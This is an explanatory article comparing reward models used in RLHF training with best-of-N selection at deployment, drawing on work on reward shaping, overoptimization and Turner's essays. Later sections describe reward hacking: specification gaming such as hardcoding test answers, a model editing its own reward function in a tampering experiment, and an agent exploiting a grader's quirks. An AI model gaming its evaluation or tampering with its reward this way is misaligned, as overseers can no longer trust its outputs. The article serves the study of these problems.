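# Using a training reward model to choose outputs at deployment

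## What a reward model does in training and what it does in selection

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a candidate output and returns a numerical score for the output's quality. Developers of language models build reward models because the qualities they want in an answer are hard to write as a formula, but a person comparing two answers can usually say which is better. Most reward models are used in training. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores are derived from people's preferences, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

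After training, a developer can also use the reward model to select outputs without changing the policy. The policy generates several answers to a user's prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes both uses of the standard reward model, which can supply the reward for RLHF or rank a handful of outputs to pick the top one.

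### How developers fit a reward model

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which labelers see a prompt with two outputs and mark the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 such judgments on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number.

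To connect that number with the labelers' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers output A to output B for prompt x:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. If the two scores are equal the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters until the labelers' actual choices come out as probable as possible, which is the same as making the average of this loss small:

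loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower, so confident mistakes dominate training.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so comparisons identify only score differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Adding 10 to every score leaves the fit unchanged. So does adding a different constant for each prompt, because labelers compare outputs to the same prompt. The zero point is therefore a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, this does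 not establish that the first is better, because no labeler compared them.

Where answers are right or wrong, developers can fit the score to correctness labels instead. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did this for grade-school mathematics. They fine-tuned a language model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability p that a solution is correct. The standard loss for such labels is −log p for a correct solution and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. This score does have a zero point, and a value of 0.9 is supposed to mean that nine in ten such solutions are right, whatever the problem. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions labeled correct reach the right answer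 by bad reasoning, and that the verifier learns to count those as correct.

The literature sorts scorers by what they look at and how they produce the number:

- An outcome reward model scores a finished output.
- A process reward model scores each intermediate step of a chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect.
- A generative reward model is a language model that receives instructions on how to judge and writes out its verdict as text.
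- A program-based scorer runs a fixed check, such as whether a numerical answer matches the known one or whether a reply avoids the letter u as the prompt demanded.

The terminology is inconsistent. *V-STaR* (2024) uses "verifier" and "outcome-supervised reward model" for the same thing, and Lambert complains that "outcome reward model" has come to cover several different constructions. A developer can also pair correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. The data are about correctness, but the result is still a Bradley-Terry score, which has no fixed zero and can't be read as the probability that a solution is correct.

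### In training, scores move the weights

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes one or more outputs for each, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score that the policy would get on that prompt on average. What remains is the advantage, which is positive for outputs that did better than usual and negative for those that did worse. The weights then move a little:

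change in weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)

In this formula, π(y | x) is the policy's probability of producing output y for prompt x, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to shift the weights to make y more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The slightly changed policy then generates new outputs, and the cycle repeats for thousands of batches or more.

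Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline and in how they keep the steps small. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Stiennon and colleagues used, trains a separate model to predict the expected reward. Its objective gives no further gain for changing an output's probability by more than a set ratio within one round of updates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common for reasoning tasks, replaces the separate model with a group of outputs sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

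Left to itself this process would chase the score wherever it led, including into outputs that the reward model scores well by mistake. Developers therefore usually add a penalty on the distance between the policy and a frozen reference policy, most often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The full objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own outputs, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same outputs. It measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs similar to those that the reward model saw during its own training.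 The second reason amounts to an admission that the score is trustworthy only within a region. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off when the reward comes from checking answers and not from a preference model.

This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write out. The best policy's probability for each output is the reference probability multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Real training only approaches this solution, but the formula shows that the size of a score matters, not just its rank.

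### In selection, scores pick one output and change nothing else

Best-of-N takes three steps for each prompt x:

1. Sample N outputs y₁, …, y_N from the policy.
2. Compute the score r(x, yᵢ) of each.
3. Return the output with the highest score and discard the rest.

Selection helps only if the samples differ. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning their solution-generating model after two passes through the data because its solutions became too similar after that. For the same reason, developers sample with some randomness instead of taking the policy's single most likely answer. N is typically modest. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used 4, 16 and 64, and Cobbe and colleagues usually used 100.

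In best-of-N selection, only N controls how strongly the reward model influences the output. At N = 1 the reward model has no influence, and as N grows the returned output comes from further out in the upper tail of the scores. A short formula converts N into a KL divergence, which puts both uses on the same scale. The two uses also need compute at different times. Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their larger policy with reinforcement learning, but they did this only once, and the finished policy answers with a single sample and no reward model. Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy, but it has to generate and score N outputs for every prompt for as long as the system runs.

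Best-of-N is also called reranking or rejection sampling. The name "rejection sampling" can mislead because Lambert reserves it for a training method in which developers generate outputs, score them, and fine-tune the policy on the high-scoring ones instead of giving them to users.

### What each use depends on

In an invented example, a policy writes four outputs to one prompt, A, B, C and D, which score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5. Best-of-4 returns A. The mean score is 0.5, so a training step that uses the group mean as its baseline gives advantages of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −2.0. The step makes A much more likely, B slightly more likely and D much less likely, and does not push C either way. The table shows how changing the scores affects both uses.

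| Change to the scores | Scores of A, B, C, D | Best-of-4 returns | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −1.5 | A | 1.5, 0.5, 0, −2.0 |
| Add 10 to each | 12.0, 11.0, 10.5, 8.5 | A | 1.5, 0.5, 0, −2.0 |
| Multiply each by 3 | 6.0, 3.0, 1.5, −4.5 | A | 4.5, 1.5, 0, −6.0 |
| Replace each score r by e^r | 7.39, 2.72, 1.65, 0.22 | A | 4.39, −0.28, −1.35, −2.77 |
| Raise B alone by 1.2 | 2.0, 2.2, 0.5, −1.5 | B | 1.2, 1.4, −0.3, −2.3 |

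Adding 10 to every score for a prompt affects neither use. Best-of-N picks the same output because the ranking doesn't change. Training is also unaffected on average, even without the group mean as a baseline. The probabilities of all possible outputs to a prompt sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own outputs is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Multiplying that average by a number fixed for the prompt still gives zero. Without a baseline, the offset would still make individual steps noisier, which is the practical reason for having one. This matters because a Bradley-Terry fit leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. A rule such as answering only when the top score exceeds 1 would depend on that undetermined offset.

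Multiplying the scores by 3 doesn't change which output is selected, but it triples every advantage. In a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty, this has the same effect as tripling the learning rate and cutting β to a third. If these four outputs were the only possible ones, equally likely under the reference policy, and β were 1, the optimal policy would give A 62% of the time with the original scores and 94% of the time with the tripled scores. GRPO is a partial exception because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the multiplication.

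The exponential preserves the order of the scores but widens the gaps between the highest ones. Best-of-4 still returns A, as it would under any transformation that preserves the order. But B's advantage changes sign, because A's transformed score raises the average above B's. A training step therefore makes B more likely with the original scores and less likely with the transformed ones. GRPO's division leaves the sign unchanged. The same problem can arise in practice with a verifier's probability and the logit from which it is computed. Both always put solutions in the same order, so a developer can use either for ranking but has to choose between them for training.

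In the last row, by contrast, raising B's score from 1.0 to 2.2 puts it just ahead of A. Training still makes both A and B more likely, but now slightly favors B. Selection switches from A to B, so the user gets a different answer. Best-of-N depends on less of the score information than training does, but a small change in which the top-scoring output is overtaken switches its result entirely, while training shifts only gradually.

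### Averages before release, single choices after it

Each training step pools scores from many prompts and outputs, and a run consists of many small steps, so a wrong score on one output has little effect. Much of the effect of random errors cancels out, but systematic errors add up. For example, when a labeler had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues ranked the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. A policy trained on scores with this error will drift toward longer summaries. Best-of-N does not average out random errors within a prompt, so if an error gives a bad output the highest score, the user receives that output.

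Training also ends in a fixed set of weights, which developers can examine before anyone else uses them. They can compare checkpoints, have people read samples, and discard a run that went wrong. For example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, reports the best intermediate checkpoint across several settings for policies trained with PPO. Developers can also test best-of-N in advance on a sample of prompts. But after release, a trained policy runs without the reward model, while best-of-N uses it to choose an output for every live prompt. Developers can't examine those choices in advance, and some will involve kinds of prompt that appeared in neither the reward model's training data nor the tests.

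Selection limits the effect of scoring errors more than training does, because best-of-N can only return an output that the policy generates without the reward model's help. An output that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing among 100 samples, and if it doesn't appear, a scoring error can't cause it to reach a user. Over many training steps, however, a scoring error can make that rare output the policy's usual one.

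### Where the practice came from

Stiennon and colleagues used reward models in both ways in their work on summarization. They trained their main policies with reinforcement learning. They used best-of-N selection for a secondary question, whether their reward models were better optimization targets than ROUGE, an older automatic measure that compares a summary with a human-written one. Selection let them optimize for each measure by a chosen amount without training a new policy every time.

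Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier to choose among solutions and trained it on the kind it would face. They never used it to reward the policy during training. They cite an earlier sample-and-rank system for collaborative storytelling as a precedent.

Nakano and colleagues tested both uses in WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a web browser. They trained one reward model on about 16,000 comparisons, then used it both as the reward for PPO with a KL penalty and to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The systems they evaluated in most detail used the reward model only for selection. By 2025, using reward models in both ways was routine enough that Malik and colleagues judged their benchmark by how well it predicted the results of each, testing 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection and 17 in PPO runs.

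When a reward model selects outputs at deployment, the result for each prompt depends entirely on which output scores highest, and nobody checks that output. A score that was accurate enough for training may not be accurate enough for this. The practice spread partly because it looks safe, since the reward model already exists, has already improved a policy, and only has to rank a few outputs.

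## Reward as a training tool and reward as a statement of the goal

Reinforcement learning research, most of which predates language models, can explain why a reward may train an agent well and still be a poor description of what its designer wants. A reward function can state the goal, by ranking outcomes according to how much the designer wants them, or serve as a training tool, in which case it only has to produce an agent that behaves well. Designers usually use one function for both. This is harmless if the agent can plan and learn without limits, but real agents can't. A reward that makes up for an agent's weaknesses can be badly wrong as a statement of the goal.

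### The best reward depends on the agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as an optimization problem of its own, now known as the optimal reward problem. They keep two functions apart. The reward drives the agent's learning, while a utility function scores the agent's whole history by the designer's standard. (In their paper evolution plays the designer, and the utility is fitness.) The optimal reward is the one that gets the most utility out of this particular agent:

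R* = argmax_R E[U(h) | agent G uses R in environment M]

Here h is the history that results when the agent acts, U(h) is the designer's utility for that history, and argmax_R picks the R with the highest average utility. R affects the result only through what G does with it. If the designer swaps G for a different agent, R* can change even though U stays the same.

One of their experiments puts an agent on a 6 × 6 grid for 75,000 time steps, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by 1 for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many produced fitter agents than any reward based on hunger alone. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but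 not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the hunger-only ones penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too seldom. The designer does not care about thirst itself and penalizes it because this kind of learner otherwise discovers the value of water too slowly.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied the agent's limits directly. Their agent is a bird in a small grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The researchers added a second term that rewards the agent for actions it has not taken recently in its current situation, then searched for the best mix of the two terms.

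In the first experiment, the bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, it moves at random whatever the reward. With eight or more steps, it can always find a route to the worm, and no other reward beats the designer's own. Between those extremes, the mixed reward does better than the designer's, in some cases matching what the designer's reward achieves with two more steps of planning.

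In the second experiment, the bird plans without a depth limit but can see the worm only when standing on it. Given the designer's own reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one about every 170. Given the best mixed reward, which weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989, it ate one about every 13 steps. A bird that tracked the worm's possible locations ate one about every 9. Taken literally, the mixed reward describes an animal that values variety much more than food. It produces a good forager because a bird that can't see worms or remember where it has looked finds them by not repeating itself.

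In another of their experiments, the bird's model of the world failed in one dark room, and the best reward penalized the bird for visiting places where its predictions were wrong. With that reward, worms per step rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that goes around the room. A bird with an accurate model would gain nothing from the penalty, so the best reward depends on the agent. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a special reward generally helps less as the agent becomes less limited.

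These searches took a lot of computation because each candidate reward needed its own simulated lifetimes. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) replaced them with a method that adjusts the reward by gradient ascent while the agent runs. In both cases, researchers judge a reward by the behavior of the agent that uses it. Language model developers do something similar, less formally, when they keep the reward model whose trained policy people like best. People's preference for that policy is evidence about the reward model together with the training procedure, and doesn't show what a different procedure would do with the same scores.

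### The same reward with a stronger planner

A reward designed to help a weak agent may harm a stronger agent's performance. In an invented example, an agent stands in a corridor with a goal five steps to its right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 40 steps. The agent looks only two steps ahead, so it can't see the goal from its starting point. The designer therefore adds a reward of 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left. The best two-step plan now begins with a step right at every position, so the agent walks straight to the goal and collects 5 + 10 = 15.

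A planner that considers all 40 steps gets a higher total by shuttling back and forth, because it collects 1 for every step right and loses nothing for steps left. It arrives on step 39, after 22 steps right and 17 left, for a total of 22 + 10 = 32.

Even a short lookahead is enough to show this. Suppose the agent looks three steps ahead and is standing next to the goal. Stepping onto the goal earns a reward of 11. Stepping left, then right, then right again earns 0 + 1 + 11 = 12, so the agent steps left. From there its best plan is to head for the goal, which brings it back to the same spot and the same choice. It steps onto the goal only when too few steps remain for the detour. The table compares three versions of the reward, with ties going to the shorter route.

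| Reward | Looks 2 steps ahead | Looks 3 steps ahead | Plans all 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at the goal only | Wanders until the goal is 2 steps away | Wanders until the goal is 3 steps away | Walks straight there, collects 10 |
| Also 1 per step right, 0 per step left | Walks straight there, collects 15 | Shuttles, arrives at step 39, collects 32 | Shuttles, arrives at step 39, collects 32 |
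| Also 1 per step right, −1 per step left | Walks straight there, collects 15 | Walks straight there, collects 15 | Walks straight there, collects 15 |

A designer who tested the second reward only on the two-step agent would have seen perfect behavior no matter how many tests they ran, because the fault has no effect until the agent searches one step further.

### Shaping rewards that leave the goal alone

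Subtracting 1 for each step left fixes the reward function because a detour no longer increases the total reward. Every route to the goal ends five steps to the right of where the agent began, so steps right minus steps left is always 5 and the total reward is always 15.

Researchers call such extra payments reward shaping, and the loop in the corridor has a real precedent. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm, who were training an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarded it for progress toward a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

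extra reward for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent discounts later rewards. In the corridor, γ is 1 and the potential is the agent's distance to the right of its starting point, so a step right adds 1 to the reward and a step left subtracts 1. Over a whole path, the intermediate potentials cancel and only the first and last remain, so a loop adds no net reward.

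Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Conversely, they proved that any other change to the reward, except the positive linear rescaling familiar from utility theory, can make the optimal policy worse under the original reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterizing all transformations that preserve optimal policies.

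The guarantee covers optimal policies only. A limited agent may well behave differently once the designer adds a potential-based term, and that is the reason for adding it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, worked out what the term does for such an agent by comparing it with an old device from game-playing programs. A program that can't search to the end of the game stops after some number of moves and adds an estimate of how good the final position looks. This estimate is a leaf-evaluation heuristic, so called because the final positions are the leaves of the search tree. If a planner looks H steps ahead, the potential-based terms along a path add up to

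γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

Every plan starts from the current state s_0, so the second part is the same for all of them. The first part is an estimate attached to the last state the planner considers. Potential-based shaping is therefore effectively the same as leaf evaluation, and the two-step agent in the corridor walks right because plans that end further right score higher.

A potential-based bonus is the same for any two paths with the same start, end and length, but an unrestricted reward can favor one of them because of what happens along the way. Whether this helps depends on the planner. If the planner examines every path up to its horizon, a perfect leaf estimate corrects its only error, so an unrestricted reward adds no benefit. Most practical planners sample paths instead, so their estimates are noisy throughout the tree, and picking the largest of several noisy estimates biases the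 result upward. Sorg and colleagues report that for these planners the best unrestricted reward outperforms the best leaf heuristic, because it can offset errors anywhere in the tree.

The rewards that help a limited planner most lie outside the class that the 1999 theorem guarantees to be safe when someone improves the planner. A designer who tunes a reward to get the best results from the current agent therefore has no general reason to expect it to suit an improved one.

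The guarantee doesn't cover a learned reward model either. If a language model receives a single score at the end of each output, a potential-based term can only add the same amount to the score of every output for a given prompt, which affects neither training nor selection. The errors that matter in a reward model raise the scores of some outputs relative to others for the same prompt, and no theorem guarantees that such errors leave the best output unchanged.

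### A designed reward as evidence about intent

Potential-based shaping requires the designer to write the reward in a safe form. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead changes how the agent interprets a reward that may be wrong. The agent treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, since the designer chose one that led to good behavior in the environment they had in mind. It uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each possible goal, based on how sensible that choice would have been if the goal were the true one.

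"Inverse Reward Design" uses as its main example a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The designer never thinks about lava, so the reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shorter way. A robot that treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants infers that a designer who hated lava and one who didn't mind it would have written the same reward, because the setting they had in mind contained no lava. It therefore stays uncertain about lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around.

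The same reasoning applies to the corridor, where only the planner changes, not the map. A designer who tests with a two-step agent sees it walk straight to the goal, whether or not steps to the right have any value in themselves. A reward of 1 per step right is therefore weak evidence that the designer values those steps, and no evidence that the designer wants the agent to shuttle back and forth. A full planner that optimizes this reward as a literal statement of the goal relies on an interpretation the designer never had occasion to rule out.

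A reward model's scores are likewise evidence mainly about the kinds of output that labelers compared, but simple best-of-N selection takes every score literally.

### Turner on what reward does to a policy

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, reached a related conclusion by looking at the trained agent. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he disputed the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking agents by definition. He argued that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function describes an agent's values poorly because reward works by "chiseling cognition" into the network.

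In a policy-gradient update, the reward only scales a change in the weights, which strengthens whatever computation produced the high-scoring output. Suppose a developer rewards an agent each time it touches a diamond. The agent may come to seek diamonds, or shiny things, or the corner of the room where the diamonds usually are. Pursuing any of these could have earned the reward, and nothing in the update requires the agent to represent the reward itself. The developer would therefore have to investigate what the agent ends up pursuing.

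Turner's argument is about a policy's motives, and it is less reassuring about the policy's behavior. A policy close to the optimum of the training objective would favor whatever the reward model overrates, whether or not it is motivated to score highly. The argument is strongest when training stops well short of the optimum, as real training generally does.

A companion piece by Turner and Baker, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), criticizes designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the designer tries to make the actor care only about the score. In its example, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. He might value working hard, or he might value doing what she would evaluate as working hard, and at first she couldn't tell which. As a son of the second kind gets cleverer, he discovers quirks in her judgment. For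 instance, she has a crush on his gym teacher, so she scores plans that involve the teacher slightly higher. Eventually he finds a meaningless pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that, according to his model of her, would score 10 million, where ordinary good behavior scores 8 or 9. He has every reason to draw it, while a son who values hard work has no reason to look for such a pattern.

Turner and Baker connect this with the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated. The more options an agent compares, the more strongly it selects for such errors. An agent that compares all possible plans selects for them as strongly as possible, which is why the essay calls argmax over plans a trap. In a follow-up, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader secure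 against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that they will not train a secure one that is reasonably smarter than the actor.

His criticism doesn't apply to grading an agent's behavior during training, because the grade then shapes the agent without becoming its aim. It also doesn't apply to a person who thinks of a few plans, gives each a rough grade and takes the best, because that person isn't searching for the plan with the highest possible grade.

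### Objections and replies

One commenter on the essays argued that a safety method that gives up strong search may not survive competition, because an AI that doesn't search hard for the best plan will lose a fair contest to a rival's AI that does. Turner, who said he rarely considers more than three plans himself, thought this was backwards. He argued that an agent that searches every plan must also spend effort defending its own evaluations against the worst of those plans. An agent that reflects on its own thinking would avoid large parts of the search space and spend the effort better.

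The commenter replied that people who consider only a few plans still talk themselves into cults and disastrous ideologies, and that an AI matching a society's output would presumably have to search as much as a society does. Turner partly agreed and said he had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. But he maintained that an agent trying to avoid fooling itself runs a much smaller risk than one with an incentive to fool itself. That seems right, but it depends on the agent being able to recognize dangerous lines of thought in advance, and neither side had evidence on how often it could.

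Turner's argument is about how an agent thinks. Another objection was that the same problem arises when developers try to get it to think that way, since a developer who wants an agent to value diamonds has to instill that value by some imperfect process. If the value comes out slightly wrong, a capable agent will pursue the wrong version, and the developer is again defending an imperfect target against strong optimization. The critic who raised this also saw an advantage in graders, because an evaluator can stay undecided between diamonds and sapphires and ask for time to reflect, whereas a developer who instills a value has to choose one first.

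Turner said in the original essay that he had no objection to using a grader to train an agent that cares about diamonds. He accepted that an agent with badly chosen values would be dangerous. A reader who took his side said that both designs can go wrong in training, but the grader-seeking design also produces an agent that works to fool its own evaluator. The critic still thought it unclear which design was better overall.

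This dispute matters less for selection than for agent design. Turner's favored agent is safe from the worst plans because it isn't motivated to look for them. A program that sorts outputs by score has no motivations, so it can't be made safe this way.

### A search for high scores around a policy that may not seek them

In a later essay, Turner responded to readers who thought the frequent "reward hacking" of language models proved him wrong. He argued that the term covers two different behaviors. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce outputs that earn a high reward, such as hardcoding the answers to a set of software tests. In reward optimization, a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function or by searching at inference time for an input that maximally activates its reward model. Turner's 2022 claim was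 about reward optimization, and he thinks almost everything developers have seen is specification gaming.

Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a model gradually toward editing its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. It also tested only tampering. Turner points out that nobody has a reliable test for whether a model chooses an ordinary action because it expects a reward, since different motives can produce the same action. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about it. Their training data also includes claims that clever AIs chase reward, and they may imitate that behavior.

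Even if Turner is right that the trained policy doesn't seek reward, best-of-N at deployment selects among its outputs by score alone, whatever the reason an output scores well. The policy and the selector together perform a weak form of the inference-time search that Turner says trained models don't perform by themselves. Evidence that the policy isn't seeking reward is therefore not evidence that the whole system isn't seeking it. This conclusion is an inference from these arguments, and no experiment described here tests it.

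How much this matters depends on how strongly the system selects. With four candidates, it resembles the person who weighs a few plans and takes the best. The candidates also come from a policy that mostly writes ordinary answers, and nobody designed them to fool the reward model. A commenter in a related discussion proposed building on this by choosing the best of 10,000 samples from a model trained on good examples. The commenter argued that this is safe as long as finding an output that deceives the evaluator would take stronger selection than that. The condition is reasonable, but a developer can't know in advance how much selection it would take, and the amount may differ from one prompt to the next.

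*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, discusses helper models, which developers use to train or oversee a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly provides its training signal, and less likely to do so when it is optimized for a goal largely independent of the helper's output. The risk also depends on how much computation is available to develop an exploit. Best-of-N has two of these risk factors even if the policy has never been trained against the reward model, because it chooses among candidates entirely by the reward model's output and each increase in N adds to the search.

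## How much optimization each use applies

Best-of-N with ordinary values of N applies less optimization than reinforcement learning typically does, as measured by KL divergence from the reference policy. This counts against the common worry that selection applies more optimization than training because it always takes the top-scoring output. But selection acts on the score more directly than training does, and a search that selects repeatedly during generation can move outputs much further than ordinary best-of-N.

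### The KL divergence of best-of-N

For a given prompt, rank everything the policy could write by score, and let v be an output's percentile, the share of the policy's samples that score below it. A single sample is equally likely to land at any v between 0 and 1. The best of N samples falls below v only if all N do, which has probability v^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, N·v^(N−1), compared with a density of 1 for a single sample. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of an output at percentile v by N·v^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-N returns:

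KL = ∫₀¹ N·v^(N−1) · log(N·v^(N−1)) dv

= log N + (N − 1) · ∫₀¹ N·v^(N−1) · log v dv

= log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because the integral in the second line equals −1/N. The result depends only on N, so it measures how far the distribution moves, not how much the outputs improve. A reward model that gave each output an arbitrary fixed score would move the distribution just as far as an excellent one.

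| N | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the returned output outscores a fresh sample | Average score of the returned output, if scores follow a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.0 standard deviations above the mean |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% | 4.3 |

The best of N samples has an N/(N + 1) chance of outscoring a fresh sample, because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so once N is large, doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.69 nats.

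The factor N·v^(N−1) is at most N, so best-of-4 can make an output at most 4 times as likely as it is under the policy, even if the reward model scores that output too highly.

The formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers long treated it as exact. The derivation above assumes that two samples never tie, but a language model can write the same answer twice. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better one every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with N. At N = 4, the true value is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

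The formula is nearly exact when the policy rarely repeats an output. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. This error is negligible for a long answer that the policy would word differently each time. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula already loose at N of about 20. Best-of-N never moves the distribution further than the table shows, and usually moves it a little less.

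### The founding measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two uses directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy reward (the score the reward model gives) keeps rising while the true reward (the quality its designers care about) falls. Measuring this with human judges would have taken too many labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the true standard and called it the gold model. They generated 100,000 comparisons by marking the output with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could then optimize against a proxy as hard as they liked and measure the gold score throughout.

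For selection, Gao and colleagues ran best-of-N on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, at first up to N = 1,000, which gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats from the original policy. For training, they ran PPO on a policy of the same size, without a KL penalty in most runs. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so how far the policy moves depends on when the developer stops the run. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They report that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to make it fall again. Lambert states this as a general rule for PPO and similar algorithms in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook.

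With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and R as the gain in gold score over the starting policy, they found that two different formulas fit:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. Loosely, a sets how fast the true reward rises and b sets how strongly it bends back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, before running the experiment to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it correctly predicted the later results. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

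The value of b fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than a smaller policy because it started from a higher gold score. However, the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

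The effect of a KL penalty is less settled. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it behaved like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance.

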